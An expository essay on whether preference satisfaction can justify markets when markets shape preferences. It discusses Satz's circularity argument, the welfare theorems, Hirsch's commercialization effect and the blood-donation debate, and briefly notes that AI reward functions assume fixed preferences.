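# Preference satisfaction as a standard when markets and AI systems shape preferences

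## How preferences became the measure of a good outcome

The preference-satisfaction standard is the view that an outcome is better for people the more it gives them what they prefer. Economists rely on it when they defend markets and when they weigh the costs and benefits of a new road, and AI developers rely on something close to it when they train a system to give the answers that people choose. Both normally treat preferences as given, meaning fixed before the process starts and independent of it. This assumption is often harmless, but when a market or an AI system changes what people want, its defenders have no fixed set of preferences to judge it by.

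### Rankings and choices

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to a particular person, so Ben's preference for tea over coffee does not make tea the better drink. It is comparative because it ranks tea above coffee without settling whether Ben likes either. Economists usually also assume that a person can compare any two options and that the comparisons do not run in a circle, so someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water also ranks tea above water. With such a ranking, an economist can assign higher numbers to higher-ranked options and call the numbers utility.

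Nobody can see a person's ranking directly, so economists infer it from what the person chooses or ask the person about it. They call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. In the simplest version of the method, if a person picks X when Y was also on offer, then X ranks at least as high as Y for that person. A preference that someone reports when asked is a stated preference.

Inferring preferences from choices and asking people about them can both go wrong. The Encyclopedia describes a dinner guest, Erna, who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. An observer who infers her ranking from her choices alone has to conclude that she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple and also prefers the reverse, when the only difference is whether the apple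 is the last piece of fruit. Asking her would clear this up. It can also reveal preferences that no choice could, such as a preference for winning a lottery over losing it. But people can answer carelessly or give the answer that sounds best.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. The proposal was very influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists did not go that far. They continued to treat preference as a mental ranking and choice as evidence of it, and the case of Erna's apple is a good reason to do so.

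### What a market does with a set of preferences

Suppose Ana has ten apples and Ben has ten pears. Ana would give up to two apples for a pear, and Ben would give up to two pears for an apple. Each one-for-one swap leaves both better off by their own rankings, so they trade until Ana has all the pears and Ben has all the apples. They stop there because Ben would want at least two pears for an apple, and Ana would give at most half a pear. Economists call this outcome Pareto efficient, after Vilfredo Pareto, because no change could make one person better off by their own ranking without making another worse off. The starting point was not Pareto efficient, since trading made both of them better off.

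The first welfare theorem extends the result from two people with fruit to a whole economy. The philosopher Debra Satz (2010) explains it in *What Do Markets Do?*, the opening chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*. Under perfect competition, every market equilibrium is Pareto efficient. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good, together with the trades that people make at those prices. The theorem's conditions are demanding. No buyer or seller can have monopoly power. People must know what they are trading and be able to trust each other to keep the bargain. No exchange can harm or help a third party, as happens when a factory's smoke harms the neighbours. There must also be a market in everything that people want to trade.

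The fruit example is enough to show the proof. Suppose an apple and a pear each have a price of one, and Ana and Ben can each afford ten pieces. Consider a different division of the twenty pieces that Ana ranks above what she bought and Ben ranks no lower than what he bought. Ana's new share must cost more than ten, or she would have bought it. Ben's must cost at least ten, or he could have bought it, spent the change on more fruit, and done better than he did. Together the two shares must cost more than twenty, but all the fruit costs only twenty, so no such division exists. The same argument works for any number of people and goods, provided that a person with money left over always wants to buy something more.

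This argument takes Ana's and Ben's rankings as given. If each had the other's ranking, so that Ana would give two pears for an apple and Ben two apples for a pear, the original holdings would be Pareto efficient. If Ana had the pears and Ben the apples, both would want to swap back. The theorem is true in both cases because it concerns only what Satz calls "efficiency relative to those wants". It gives no reason to think that one set of wants is better than the other, or that the wants will stay the same while people trade.

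Efficiency also doesn't settle whether the distribution is fair. Satz cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that an outcome can be Pareto efficient while some people are destitute and others live in luxury, as long as any help for the poor would make the rich worse off. Economists reply with a second theorem: under somewhat stronger conditions, competition can lead to any Pareto efficient outcome from a suitable starting distribution. A critic who dislikes the result can therefore redistribute first and then let the market work, but this doesn't address objections to the preferences themselves.

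In practice, almost every policy leaves somebody worse off. A new highway brings trade to some businesses and takes it from those along the old road. Many economists therefore use a looser test, the Kaldor-Hicks test, which asks whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Cost-benefit analysis in effect applies this test, and it too measures gains and losses by what people prefer.

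### Why judge by preferences at all

Preferences became the measure of a good outcome partly out of respect for people. An adult usually knows her own life better than an official does, and overruling her about it treats her as a child. Satz reports that many liberal philosophers object on this ground to a government providing health care instead of money, because the government then decides for its citizens whether health care or music lessons is the worthier goal.

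People also disagree about what a good life is, and a market lets them trade without settling that disagreement. In Satz's example, a buyer who thinks a Bible is the word of God and a seller who thinks it is a paperweight can still agree on a price. A planner who had to rank purchases by their true worth would have to take a side.

The remaining reason is about measurement. Economists before Pareto largely agreed that people act to get pleasure, and that the amount of pleasure at stake explains what they do. Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure that amount, and argued that social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. What people buy gives some evidence of that order. With the Pareto test, economists also don't have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which many of them thought impossible.

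These reasons support different conclusions. Rankings are easier to observe than pleasure, which makes them convenient data but doesn't make satisfying them good for anyone. Respect and disagreement are moral reasons and carry more weight, but they mainly support leaving people free to choose. That is a weaker claim than that people are better off whenever they get what they prefer. People want things because of false beliefs, for the sake of others, or out of spite. Satz asks whether the world has really improved when a sadist gets his wish to inflict pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers hold that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, and those who keep some version of the standard usually filter or correct the preferences first.

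### From the pin factory to given ends

Economists did not always take wants as given. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) opens with a chapter on the division of labor, which describes a pin factory where ten workers, each doing a small part of the job, made more than 48,000 pins a day. Smith estimated that none of them could have made twenty a day working alone and without training. The passage is famous as a case for efficiency.

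In Book V of the same work, Smith returned to the division of labour and its effect on the worker. He argued that a man who spends his whole life on "a few simple operations", and never has to think his way out of a difficulty, becomes about as stupid as a human being can become. Much of what the man loses is ability, such as the power to judge his country's interests or to defend it in war. But his preferences change too: he cannot enjoy rational conversation, and he comes to abhor the irregular and adventurous life of a soldier. As a remedy, Smith proposed parish schools, paid for partly by the public and partly by fees low enough for a common labourer.

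Smith offered this as an observation and gave no measurements. Elsewhere he went further, claiming that a philosopher and a street porter are much alike until they are six or eight years old, and that habit, custom and education account for most of the later difference. Satz concedes that establishing this claim might take detailed psychology and sociology. She uses Smith to raise a question about method. She argues that if work forms the worker's wants, an economist cannot judge the labour market by its efficiency alone, and a defence of markets that appeals only to preference satisfaction becomes circular.

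In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras shifted the central problem of economics to how to divide given, scarce resources among competing uses. Jevons asked how a given population, with given resources, should employ its labour to get the most utility from the product. The answer is to compare gains and losses at the margin. For example, a farmer moves land from wheat to barley until the last acre gains exactly as much in its new use as it loses in the old one. The same rule covered land, labour, capital and consumer goods, which Smith and his successors had explained separately. Walras linked all the markets in a single system of equations. The theory that grew out of this work takes preferences, resources and forms of property as given and derives prices from them, so it no longer considers how a worker's job changes what he wants.

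Satz thinks the marginalists, named for that reasoning about the last acre, changed the questions economists asked more than they refuted the older economists. That seems right, though economics also gained a good deal from the change. She grants that the new models were easier to work with and produced important insights, and they later led to the first welfare theorem.

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, made the practice part of the definition of economics. He wrote that economics studies behaviour as a relationship between ends and "scarce means which have alternative uses". Smith had classed opera dancers as unproductive labourers, but Robbins considered their labour productive simply because people value it. DBx (2023), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes a passage from the second edition in which Robbins added that the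 ends may be noble or base and that the economist is not concerned with them as such. DBx finds the point almost trite to a well-trained economist, which suggests how widely economists came to accept it.

Robbins accepted that wants change, and he lists changes in ends among the things that alter relative values. He left judgements of those ends out of economics. This is a fairly modest rule about what a science should study. But an economist who calls one outcome better than another because it satisfies more of people's wants is making a value judgement, which Robbins's definition does not support.

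### Four causes of a changed choice

People's choices can change after a market opens, or after they start using a product, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose Ana buys apples every Saturday, but one Saturday she buys pears instead. There are four possible explanations.

1. The price of apples has gone up. Ana still likes apples better, but not by enough to pay the difference, and she would have made the same decision last week at the same price.
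2. She has learned something, perhaps that the grower uses a spray she wants to avoid. She wants the same things from fruit as before and has a new belief about which fruit provides them.
3. The options are different. The stall has a new variety of pear, or it sells a mealier apple under the old name. Erna's orange belongs here too, since its presence meant that the apple was no longer the last piece of fruit.
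4. Prices, beliefs and fruit are all as they were, and Ana now ranks pears above apples.

Only the fourth case is a change of preference. Philosophers sometimes speak of preference change in the second case too, since Ana's attitude to the grower's apples is different. But her ranking of the results, such as eating the spray or not eating it, is the same, and she would use that ranking to judge whether the market serves her well. In the first three cases Ana can compare the two Saturdays by a single ranking, while in the fourth she has two rankings, which may differ on which Saturday went better.

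An observer at the stall sees Ana buy the same bag of pears in each case. The observer can sometimes test why she switched by restoring the old price or the old apple and seeing whether she switches back. Testing the effect of information is harder, because nobody can make her forget about the spray.

Some economists doubt that the fourth case is ever needed to explain behaviour. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, incomes and information, can account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising. On their account, a person who listens to more and more music has not acquired a new taste. She has built up a skill that lets her get more enjoyment out of each hour of listening. If they are right, markets do not alter preferences and the standard is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits their paper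 with persuading economists largely to abandon the subject of preference change, but doubts that the method can cover every case, since formal models in which only beliefs change can represent only some changes of preference. Ordinary experience also suggests that preferences change. Adults who avoid the games they loved at five do not do so because the price went up or because they found out something about the games. And an economist who may always assume a hidden skill or a hidden price can explain any behaviour with stable preferences, so a successful explanation of this kind is weak evidence that the preferences were stable.

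Developers who train AI systems on human choices usually assume, as the marginalists did, that people's ranking of outcomes is fixed. The system learns one reward function from people's past choices. This function assigns a number to each outcome, and the system then learns to act in ways that make that number as high as possible. If the system's behaviour changes how people rank the outcomes, the reward function still contains their earlier ranking.

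## Satz's argument that the justification is circular

If a process changes how people rank outcomes, anyone who wants to judge it by people's preferences has to decide which ranking to use. Satz uses this difficulty to object to the usual defence of markets. She makes the objection in a few lines of the second chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* and answers one reply in a footnote. She writes that economists in Pareto's tradition justify markets by saying that they let people satisfy their preferences as well as their means allow. But if markets importantly shape people's preferences, then "it is circular to appeal to a market's ability to satisfy those preferences" as the central justification. She adds that people's preferences cannot provide an unambiguous ranking of market outcomes if those preferences depend on markets.

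### The argument in five steps

1. The central justification for markets is that they satisfy people's preferences as far as resources allow.
2. Markets play an important part in shaping those preferences.
3. So the preferences in the justification depend partly on the markets in question.
4. Preferences that depend on markets cannot unambiguously rank market outcomes against the alternatives.
5. So preference satisfaction cannot be the central justification for markets.

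Step 1 is the view Satz attacks, and step 2 is a factual claim that evidence could support or undermine. Step 3 follows from step 2. It matters because, as the economist McCain points out in *Endogenous Preference and Coalition Formation*, economists use preferences for two purposes. Preferences help determine which outcome people reach, and they are also the standard for judging that outcome. The same ranking can serve both purposes without trouble if people had it before the process began.

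The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Satz supports with the example of education. Suppose a boy hates his reading lessons at six and is glad of them at sixteen. The lessons made him worse off by his earlier preferences and better off by his later ones. An education minister with a complete record of what he wanted at both ages could not tell from it which age to go by. Satz thinks the same problem comes up whenever a policy or an institution changes preferences.

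### What comes from Smith

Satz credits Smith with the insight behind the argument, and the claim that markets shape preferences is close to his view. He thought that a market changes workers, such as those in the pin factory, through the division of labour. A larger market lets manufacturers divide the work more finely, which leaves each worker with less to think about. Satz introduces the word "preferences" when she describes the result as a change in the worker's "preferences and capabilities".

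The rest of the argument does not come from Smith. He wrote more than a century before Pareto and did not defend markets by how well they satisfy preferences, so he had no reason to call that defence circular. On Satz's reading, he valued markets mainly because they helped to free people from feudal dependence. He could also easily choose between a person's preferences before and after schooling. He thought that a man who went to work as a boy, without an education, has no ideas with which to amuse himself. Smith was judging what makes a life go well, and the man may not miss the ideas.

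Several economists made much of this argument before Satz. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked in 1971 whether theorems about efficiency, which assume fixed tastes, are relevant to an economy that changes tastes. Albert and Hahnel quote him at length in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* and credit Herbert Gintis with first asking whether Pareto efficiency has any moral significance in such an economy. Bowles (1998) wrote in *Endogenous Preferences* that if institutions affect preferences, nobody can coherently evaluate a new institution without accounting for that effect. Satz adds the charge of circularity and uses it to argue that economists should not treat all markets alike.

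### Three meanings of "circular"

In logic, an argument is circular if one of its premises assumes the conclusion. The defence of markets is not circular in this sense. Its premises are that outcomes are better the more they satisfy people's preferences, and that markets satisfy preferences better than the alternatives do. Neither premise assumes that markets are good, even if people got all their preferences from advertising. The origin of a want also does not show that satisfying it is worthless, as Friedrich Hayek argued against John Kenneth Galbraith. The defence would be circular only if its defender, when asked which preferences to count, chose the ones people form in markets on the grounds that markets are the better arrangement, and Satz does not accuse anyone of doing this.

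A different complaint is that the standard changes along with the thing it is supposed to measure. If people who grow up with a market rank the outcomes differently from people who grow up without it, there are two answers to the question of which outcome people prefer. This reading fits Satz's text best, because her main complaint is that the ranking is ambiguous, and in her footnote she asks whether to use the preferences from before or after the change.

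"Circular" can also mean that a regime passes the test by producing people who approve of it. In a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote, the economist Robert Pollak wrote that if tastes are malleable enough, the welfare theorem may amount to little more than the observation that people "come to want what they get". Albert and Hahnel warn that people may have adjusted their desires to what was available. A match between those desires and the goods on offer may then be only a sign of social stability, though an economist would normally conclude from it that the economy is working well.

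The standard can shift even when neither regime has produced any approval, as happens if the people under each regime envy those under the other. A regime can also produce its supporters' approval without the standard shifting, if people from elsewhere would approve of it too and everyone therefore ranks the regimes the same way.

Satz touches on self-produced approval in a footnote, where she answers a defender of markets who does not care what people want or how they came to want it. This defender only wants to satisfy as many of each person's preferences as possible, and believes that markets do this best. Satz replies that the circularity remains, because we still do not know which preferences to use in judging a person's welfare. Her reply is a little quick, because the defender could get a definite ranking of regimes by counting how many of the preferences people have under each regime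 are satisfied there.

The ranking would have little to do with welfare. A regime could raise its total of satisfied wants by giving people a thousand trivial wants and satisfying nine hundred of them. If the defender used the proportion of wants satisfied instead, a regime could get a perfect score by teaching people to want only bread and then supplying it. Satz says that the circularity problem challenges the link between preferences and welfare, and that remark has most force against rankings like these.

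### Two ways to bring in a harvest

An invented village shows when preferences can be a basis for choosing between regimes. The villagers need help with the harvest. Under the hiring regime, each farm pays workers by the day. Under the sharing regime, nobody may hire, so neighbours work on each other's land in turn and eat together afterwards. A household under hiring ends the season with 30 coins and eats 2 suppers with its neighbours. Under sharing, it ends with 10 coins and eats 12 suppers with them. Everything else is the same.

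Hiring therefore brings 20 more coins and 10 fewer suppers. A household prefers hiring if it values a supper at less than 2 coins, and sharing if it values a supper at more.

Suppose people who grow up with hiring get used to quiet evenings and value a supper at 1 coin. For them, hiring is worth 32 coins and sharing 22. People who grow up with sharing make their friends at these suppers and value each one at 3 coins. For them, hiring is worth 36 coins and sharing 46. Each group prefers the regime it grew up with. Both groups know the facts and are ranking the same two combinations of coins and suppers, so they differ in their preferences, not in their beliefs or options. The totals show only how each group ranks the two regimes, not how well off one group is compared with the other, so sharing does not win just because 46 is more than 32.

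With other values for a supper, the villagers' preferences form other patterns:

| Pattern | Value of a supper to people raised with hiring | Value of a supper to people raised with sharing | Can preferences decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group prefers its own regime | 1 coin | 3 coins | No |
| Each group prefers the other regime | 3 coins | 1 coin | No |
| Both groups prefer hiring | 1 coin | 1.5 coins | Yes, for hiring |
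| Both groups prefer sharing | 2.5 coins | 4 coins | Yes, for sharing |

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes the two patterns of disagreement within a single person's life. A philosopher can take a teaching job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Someone else is deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt exacting ideals of marriage and prefer to be single, and if she stays single, she will keep her easier standards and prefer to be married. Advising them to choose the life they prefer helps neither, because their preferences depend on their choices. A village in which each group prefers the other regime could keep switching forever, with each generation voting to undo what the last one did.

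The two patterns of agreement show that step 4 of the argument is too strong. Preferences depend on the regime in every row of the table. Even when both groups prefer hiring, villagers who grew up with sharing value a supper 50% more. But in these two patterns every villager ranks the regimes the same way, so their preferences do rank the regimes unambiguously. Satz's premise should be that preferences cannot decide between regimes when growing up under different regimes leads people to rank them differently. The argument then shows only that preference satisfaction fails as a justification where there is such a disagreement, and somebody has to find out whether there is one.

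That is hard to find out from inside one regime. What people buy in a market is evidence of their preferences there, but weak evidence of the preferences they would have had under another arrangement. Albert and Hahnel report Pollak's related point that market behaviour shows how people rank goods given their past consumption and their surroundings. To judge people's welfare, an economist would also need to know how they rank different pasts and surroundings, which their purchases don't reveal.

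Where the groups disagree, a defender of markets needs some further principle. The preference-satisfaction standard does not supply one, because under it we should satisfy people's preferences, and both groups have preferences. Some economists and philosophers propose criteria that use earlier and later preferences together. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) argues that welfare economics remains possible if preferences change in a way that favours the status quo, but not otherwise.

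Bykvist argues that people can all prefer a life that is not better for them. Suppose all the villagers prefer hiring to sharing, however they grew up. Those who live with hiring feel neutral about their lives and would dislike sharing. Those who live with sharing like their lives, though they think they would like hiring even more. If a life is good for someone only when she likes it while living it, the sharing life is good for these villagers and the hiring life is not. So hiring cannot be better for them, although they all prefer it. Bykvist concludes that we should give up the idea that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for her.

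A defender of the standard can escape the contradiction by using only rankings, as Pareto did. But the defender must then ignore that one group likes its life and the other does not, which seems strange in an account of how well off they are.

### Which markets shape people

Even where people do disagree, the objection applies only to those who make preference satisfaction the central justification for markets. It does not affect other defences, such as the claim that markets protect people's freedom to choose. Satz agrees with some of these defences, and she judges particular markets largely by whether people can live as equals. The objection also applies to regimes other than markets. An official who defended central planning by saying that citizens who grew up with it are content would face the same question about which preferences to count.

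The argument's force also depends on how much a particular market shapes people, and Satz thinks markets differ greatly in this. Someone who sells his labour, unlike someone who sells a car, has to go with what he sells and spend his days doing what the buyer asks. No contract can specify exactly how much he will do or how well, so the employer needs some way of controlling him, and that control affects his abilities and his relationship with the employer. What he wants and can hope for also depends partly on the jobs open to him. Satz sees no comparable effect in a market for cars or apples.

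Bowles draws a similar contrast between grocery markets and firms that employ people for life, and he explains it by how people interact in each. A shopper and a grocer can trade without knowing anything about each other. An employer has to care about the worker's character, because the contract cannot guarantee effort and a worker with a strong work ethic will do more. The employer therefore has a reason to change the worker's preferences, and a long employment gives the employer time to do so. The grocer has little reason or opportunity to change the shopper's preferences.

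A market's influence on preferences creates a circularity problem only if the alternative would have influenced them differently. If a state-owned pin factory divided up the work in the same way as a private one, its workers would presumably come to want much the same things. A citizen choosing between private and state ownership could then use those preferences without circularity, even though the work had shaped them a good deal. The problem could arise in a comparison with a regime that gave workers more varied jobs, because those jobs might lead them to want different things.

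In his book review *Debra Satz, Why Some Things Should not Be for Sale*, the economist Fleurbaey objects that apples are a poor example of a harmless good. Food can poison people, sellers often know more about it than buyers, and the cheapest calories come from unhealthy food. He would prefer to distinguish acceptable trades from problematic ones within every market. Most of these dangers are not changes of preference. Food poisoning, for example, harms people without making them want bad food. But his suggestion applies to preferences too. Within the food market, a stall that sells Ana a bag of apples probably does little to change what she wants, while a company that sells sweets to small children may do a lot to change what they want.

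The Nation's *The Higher Bealism*, another review, complains more broadly that supposedly innocuous markets are far more powerful than the ones Satz condemns, and that they restrict people's political choices and economic freedom. Cars may be an example. When most people in a town own cars, shops move to the outskirts, and a newcomer who never wanted a car soon buys one. But much of this is a change in her options. She may still prefer a short walk to the shops over a drive, and buy the car because the walk is no longer available. Such effects are a good reason to look closely at a market, but they don't give her a second preference ranking, so they don't make the justification circular.

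How much the regimes differ in what they offer also matters. If hiring brought the villagers 100 more coins instead of 20, a household would have to value a supper at more than 10 coins to prefer sharing, and a change in that value from 3 coins to 1 would not change anyone's answer. Apples are probably like this. Buying and selling them may give people a taste for sweeter ones, but few people would want the government to ration apples, whatever their taste. Whether higher pay makes up for duller work is a closer question, and a person's answer could easily depend on the work she has been doing. This supports Satz's view that the charge is more serious for labour than for apples, even if the boundary between the two kinds of market is less clear than her examples suggest.

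### What is left of the welfare theorem

None of this disproves the first welfare theorem, which states that a perfectly competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The proof requires each person to have a preference ranking, regardless of where it came from. According to Albert and Hahnel, Gintis claimed that endogenous preferences make the welfare theorems false. Pollak made the safer claim that changeable tastes undermine only the first theorem's value as a guide to what is good.

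The theorem applies least to the markets that shape people most. Bowles points out that if contracts covered everything and people always kept them, as the theorem assumes, nobody would have much reason to care about a trading partner's character, or any way to change it. Real labour contracts leave a lot open, which is partly why employers can shape workers and is also why real labour markets do not meet the theorem's conditions.

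But suppose that the village's market does meet the theorem's conditions. Villagers who grew up with sharing vote to allow hiring, and at first they still value a supper at 3 coins. They reach an outcome that is Pareto efficient by their own ranking, perhaps by working fewer days for wages so that they can keep more of their suppers. Their children grow up with hiring and value a supper at 1 coin. They trade more of the suppers for money, and the outcome they reach is Pareto efficient by their ranking. The theorem holds for both generations, but the village cannot use it to judge whether allowing hiring was a good idea. The parents may think that the village has lost something, while the children may not understand why anyone wanted so many suppers.

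## Hirsch's commercialization effect

A village that allows hiring can lose something even if nobody's preferences change. A household that still wants harvest suppers cannot have them once its neighbours are all out working for wages. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch examined losses of this kind. He used the term "commercialization effect" for the way a product or activity changes when people supply it only or mainly on commercial terms instead of through informal exchange, obligation or affection. Economists usually assumed, without saying so, that selling a thing does not change it, and Hirsch thought they had overlooked this effect.

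### How a sale can change the thing sold

Many goods are the same whether or not they are bought. An apple tastes the same whether Ana buys it or picks it from a neighbour's tree. But a friend who drives you to hospital also shows that she cares about you, which a taxi driver does not. Rodrigues and Carvalho (2005), in *The Continuing Relevance of Fred Hirsch's Insights on Markets and Morality*, call this a gift value, a term they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. They also use her idea of a shared value, which a good has because a group holds it in common. Hirsch thought that both were lost when a good moved into the market.

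Hirsch's main example is sociability. As people grow richer, they have more things to enjoy but no more time, so they begin to see an evening with a friend as time taken from other things and to expect something definite in return. He wrote that the effect is to "whittle down the amount of friendship and social contact". Frequent moves make this worse, because the person you help this year will probably not be there to help you next year. Friendliness still benefits the town, but less of the benefit comes back to the friendly person, so people have less reason to be friendly.

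This can happen even if people value friendship as much as before. Prinz and Bünger (2009) argue that time-consuming goods such as friendship are losing ground because time has become more expensive, not because preferences have changed. A higher price of time does not in itself make people worse off. If a lawyer's hourly pay doubles and she then sees less of her friends, she has gained by her own ranking, because she could have kept her old hours and lived at least as well as before. But her friends lose some of her company and gain nothing from her pay rise.

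When a firm starts selling what people used to do for each other, the people whom the paid version suits best switch to it. Those who remain have fewer partners, so the informal version takes each of them more effort. It may also mean less to them, or become harder to ask for, because asking for a favour that anyone can buy begins to look like asking for money. Some people who were content with the informal version then switch too, which makes it worse again. Hirsch described the effect as cumulative. In a passage that Rodrigues and Carvalho quote, he wrote that it makes the private option "more attractive or more necessary to those who have still to adopt it".

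### Five families and a nursery

Suppose five families in a street take turns minding one another's children on Saturdays, so each family works one Saturday in five and has the other four free. Then a nursery opens that takes a family's children every Saturday for 10 coins, which just covers its costs. The families differ only in how much they value a free Saturday, and a Saturday spent minding children is worth nothing to any of them.

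The Adamses value a free Saturday at 60 coins. The circle gives them four free Saturdays in five, so it is worth an average of 48 coins a week to them. The nursery is worth 50, which is 60 minus the fee, so they leave. Each of the other four families now has to work every fourth Saturday. The Browns value a free Saturday at 45 coins, so the circle's value to them falls from 36 coins a week to about 34. The nursery is worth 35 to them, so they leave too, though they would have stayed if the Adamses had. Their departure then leads the Clarks to leave for the same reason.

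| Family | Value of a free Saturday | Value of a circle of five | Value of the circle when the family leaves | Value of the nursery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 60 | 48 | 48 (five families) | 50 |
| Brown | 45 | 36 | 34 (four families) | 35 |
| Clark | 35 | 28 | 23 (three families) | 25 |
| Davis | 25 | 20 | 13 (two families) | 15 |
| Evans | 15 | 12 | 0 (one family) | 5 |

The values are in coins per week, rounded to the nearest coin. Each family takes the better of the two options it has at the time. The Adamses end up 2 coins better off than they were in the circle of five, and the other families end up 1, 3, 5 and 7 coins worse off. Each family still values a free Saturday as much as it did at the start.

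This outcome is not even Pareto efficient. If all five families went back to the circle and the Evanses paid the Adamses 3 coins a week to stay, every family would be better off than with the nursery, though the weekly payment might spoil the circle in a different way. The first welfare theorem does not rule out this inefficiency, because its conditions do not hold. The Adamses' deal with the nursery harms four families who have no part in it, and no market existed in which those families could have paid the Adamses to stay.

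If the nursery charged 2 coins instead of 10, all five families would be better off with it than they ever were in the circle. The commercialization effect is therefore one way a market can make people worse off, but finding out whether it does requires looking at the particular market.

*Economic Growth and Social Poverty* (Antoci, Sacco and Vanin, 2001) presents a mathematical model of the same process, assuming that all people are alike. Each person divides their time between social activities and producing and consuming private goods. Social time is worth more when other people also take part, and when past contact has built up trust and shared habits, termed social capital. People shift time towards private goods when they value the extra goods more than the company they would give up.

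For a middle range of social capital, the model has a tipping point. Everyone ends up on the social side if enough people start there, and on the private side otherwise. Everyone is worse off on the private side, even though the economy grows as people move there. In the street example, it grows because the nursery's 50 coins a week count as economic output, while the families' unpaid Saturdays did not.

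Returning to social life can also be hard. Social capital shrinks when people spend little time together, and if it falls low enough, a general return would at first make everyone worse off. People would then have to coordinate and also wait for the benefits. Antoci and colleagues describe their work as theoretical and leave open how well it fits any real country.

### The commercialization bias

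Four of the five families paying for the nursery do not prefer it to the circle they used to have. An economist who had only the street's accounts would see five families paying for a nursery and nobody running a circle, and if she inferred preferences from choices in the simplest way, she would conclude that all five preferred the nursery. The Evanses' fee shows only that they prefer the nursery to minding their own children every Saturday, which was the one other option they had left.

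Hirsch called the general tendency the commercialization bias. He argued that people do too much through the market, so that "the commercial sector of our lives is unduly large", because a market responds to what a person can buy on her own. A firm can sell the Evanses a nursery place but not a street where the neighbours still take turns, since that depends on what the neighbours do. Purchases therefore show what people choose from the options that remain, not what they would choose among all possible arrangements.

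He also used the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" for the way such choices add up. Each family decides only about its own next few Saturdays and never gets to decide whether the street should have a circle. All five families became customers of the nursery, though they would have voted against it four to one if they had been asked before it opened and had foreseen the result.

Still, "unduly large" is a strong conclusion to draw from this. Purchases also don't show the problems with informal arrangements. A family may stay in a circle only because leaving would be awkward. A newcomer may never be invited, whereas a nursery takes any child whose parents can pay. Antoci and colleagues cite research that makes a similar point, that the ties linking some people can exclude others. Hirsch is right that the size of the commercial sector doesn't prove that people want it to be that large, but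 it doesn't prove that they want it smaller either.

### From worse options to different preferences

In Hirsch's case, the families' original preferences are enough to show that four of them have lost, so a defender of the preference-satisfaction standard can consistently say that the market fails it. Satz's charge of circularity arises only if people's rankings change too.

The families' preferences may well change. Suppose that after ten years with the nursery, the families have got used to owing nobody anything. Being in a neighbour's debt now makes them uncomfortable, and each family would pay 8 coins a week to avoid it. If someone offered to restart the circle with all five families, it would be worth 4 coins to the Evanses, compared with 5 for the nursery, and the other four families would also prefer the nursery. This illustrates the difficulty Satz describes, because four families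 lost by their old preferences when the circle closed, yet all five are better off without it by their new ones.

The change also hides the earlier loss. Before the change, an observer could have detected the loss by offering to restart the circle, because every family except the Adamses would have wanted to join. Now nobody wants to join, and the families may sincerely say that the nursery was an improvement.

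Hirsch expected markets to change people in roughly this way. In the passages Rodrigues and Carvalho quote, he warned that heavy use of money as an incentive could weaken people's sense of obligation until they responded only to a specific reward. He also argued that capitalism relies on trust and duty that it inherited from earlier societies and gradually erodes. The economist Albert Hirschman complained that Hirsch never clearly explained how capitalism causes this erosion. The complaint is fair, though later experiments with fines and payments have tested some possible mechanisms.

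### Titmuss and Arrow on selling blood

The best-known dispute about this effect concerns blood. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British sociologist Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where unpaid volunteers gave all the blood for transfusions, with the United States, where commercial blood banks also bought some, mostly from poor people. As Sandel (2013) summarises, Titmuss argued that the American system had chronic shortages, wasted more blood, cost more, and carried a greater risk of hepatitis. He also argued that it damaged the practice of giving, because people who see blood as something to buy and sell feel less obliged to donate it.

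The American economist Kenneth Arrow did not see why creating a market for blood should reduce the altruism in giving it. He reasoned that a market adds an option without removing any, because people who want to sell their blood can do so and those who think blood is priceless can still give it away.

Sandel, a political philosopher, answers that the market changes what it means to donate. Where blood is routinely sold, giving it away may come to seem foolish. A donor might wonder whether she is taking work from a poor person who could have sold the same pint. She might also wonder whether to give $50 instead, so the blood bank can buy a pint from a homeless man who needs the income.

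Whether Arrow is right depends on what the donor wants. If she wants a patient to have blood, and the hospital uses hers, she loses nothing because of the market. But she may want to give a stranger something that money could not have got him. Once blood is for sale, she is still legally free to donate, but she can't give that kind of gift, because her pint now saves the hospital the price of another one. Arrow assumes that each person's options stay the same when other people begin to trade, and the five families show how that can fail. Titmuss's comparison of two countries does not settle how many donors want to give such a gift, since the countries differed in much besides how they collected blood.

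Arrow also thought that altruism was scarce and that a society should therefore use self-interest where it can and keep altruism for cases where prices do not work. In a footnote, Hirsch called this a "questionable premise", because altruism may partly renew itself as people practise it. Sandel agrees and suggests that altruism may be more like a muscle that strengthens with exercise. He points out that nobody has proved that altruism runs out, but he doesn't prove his own view either. He supports it mainly with Aristotle, Rousseau and the example of a loving couple.

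Rodrigues and Carvalho point out that Hirsch's own objection applies to him, since he describes morality as a legacy that capitalism uses up. They prefer Hirschman's position that public spirit weakens if a society never calls on it and runs out if a society relies on it too much. This seems the most believable of the three views, but it is hard to apply because, as Hirschman admitted, nobody knows how much use is too little or too much.

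Payment may be worth using even if it reduces altruism. Gintis made this reply to Sandel in Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due*, denying that replacing altruistic motives with financial ones is always a social evil. A patient who needs blood may care much more about getting it than about why somebody supplied it.

### Sandel's corruption argument

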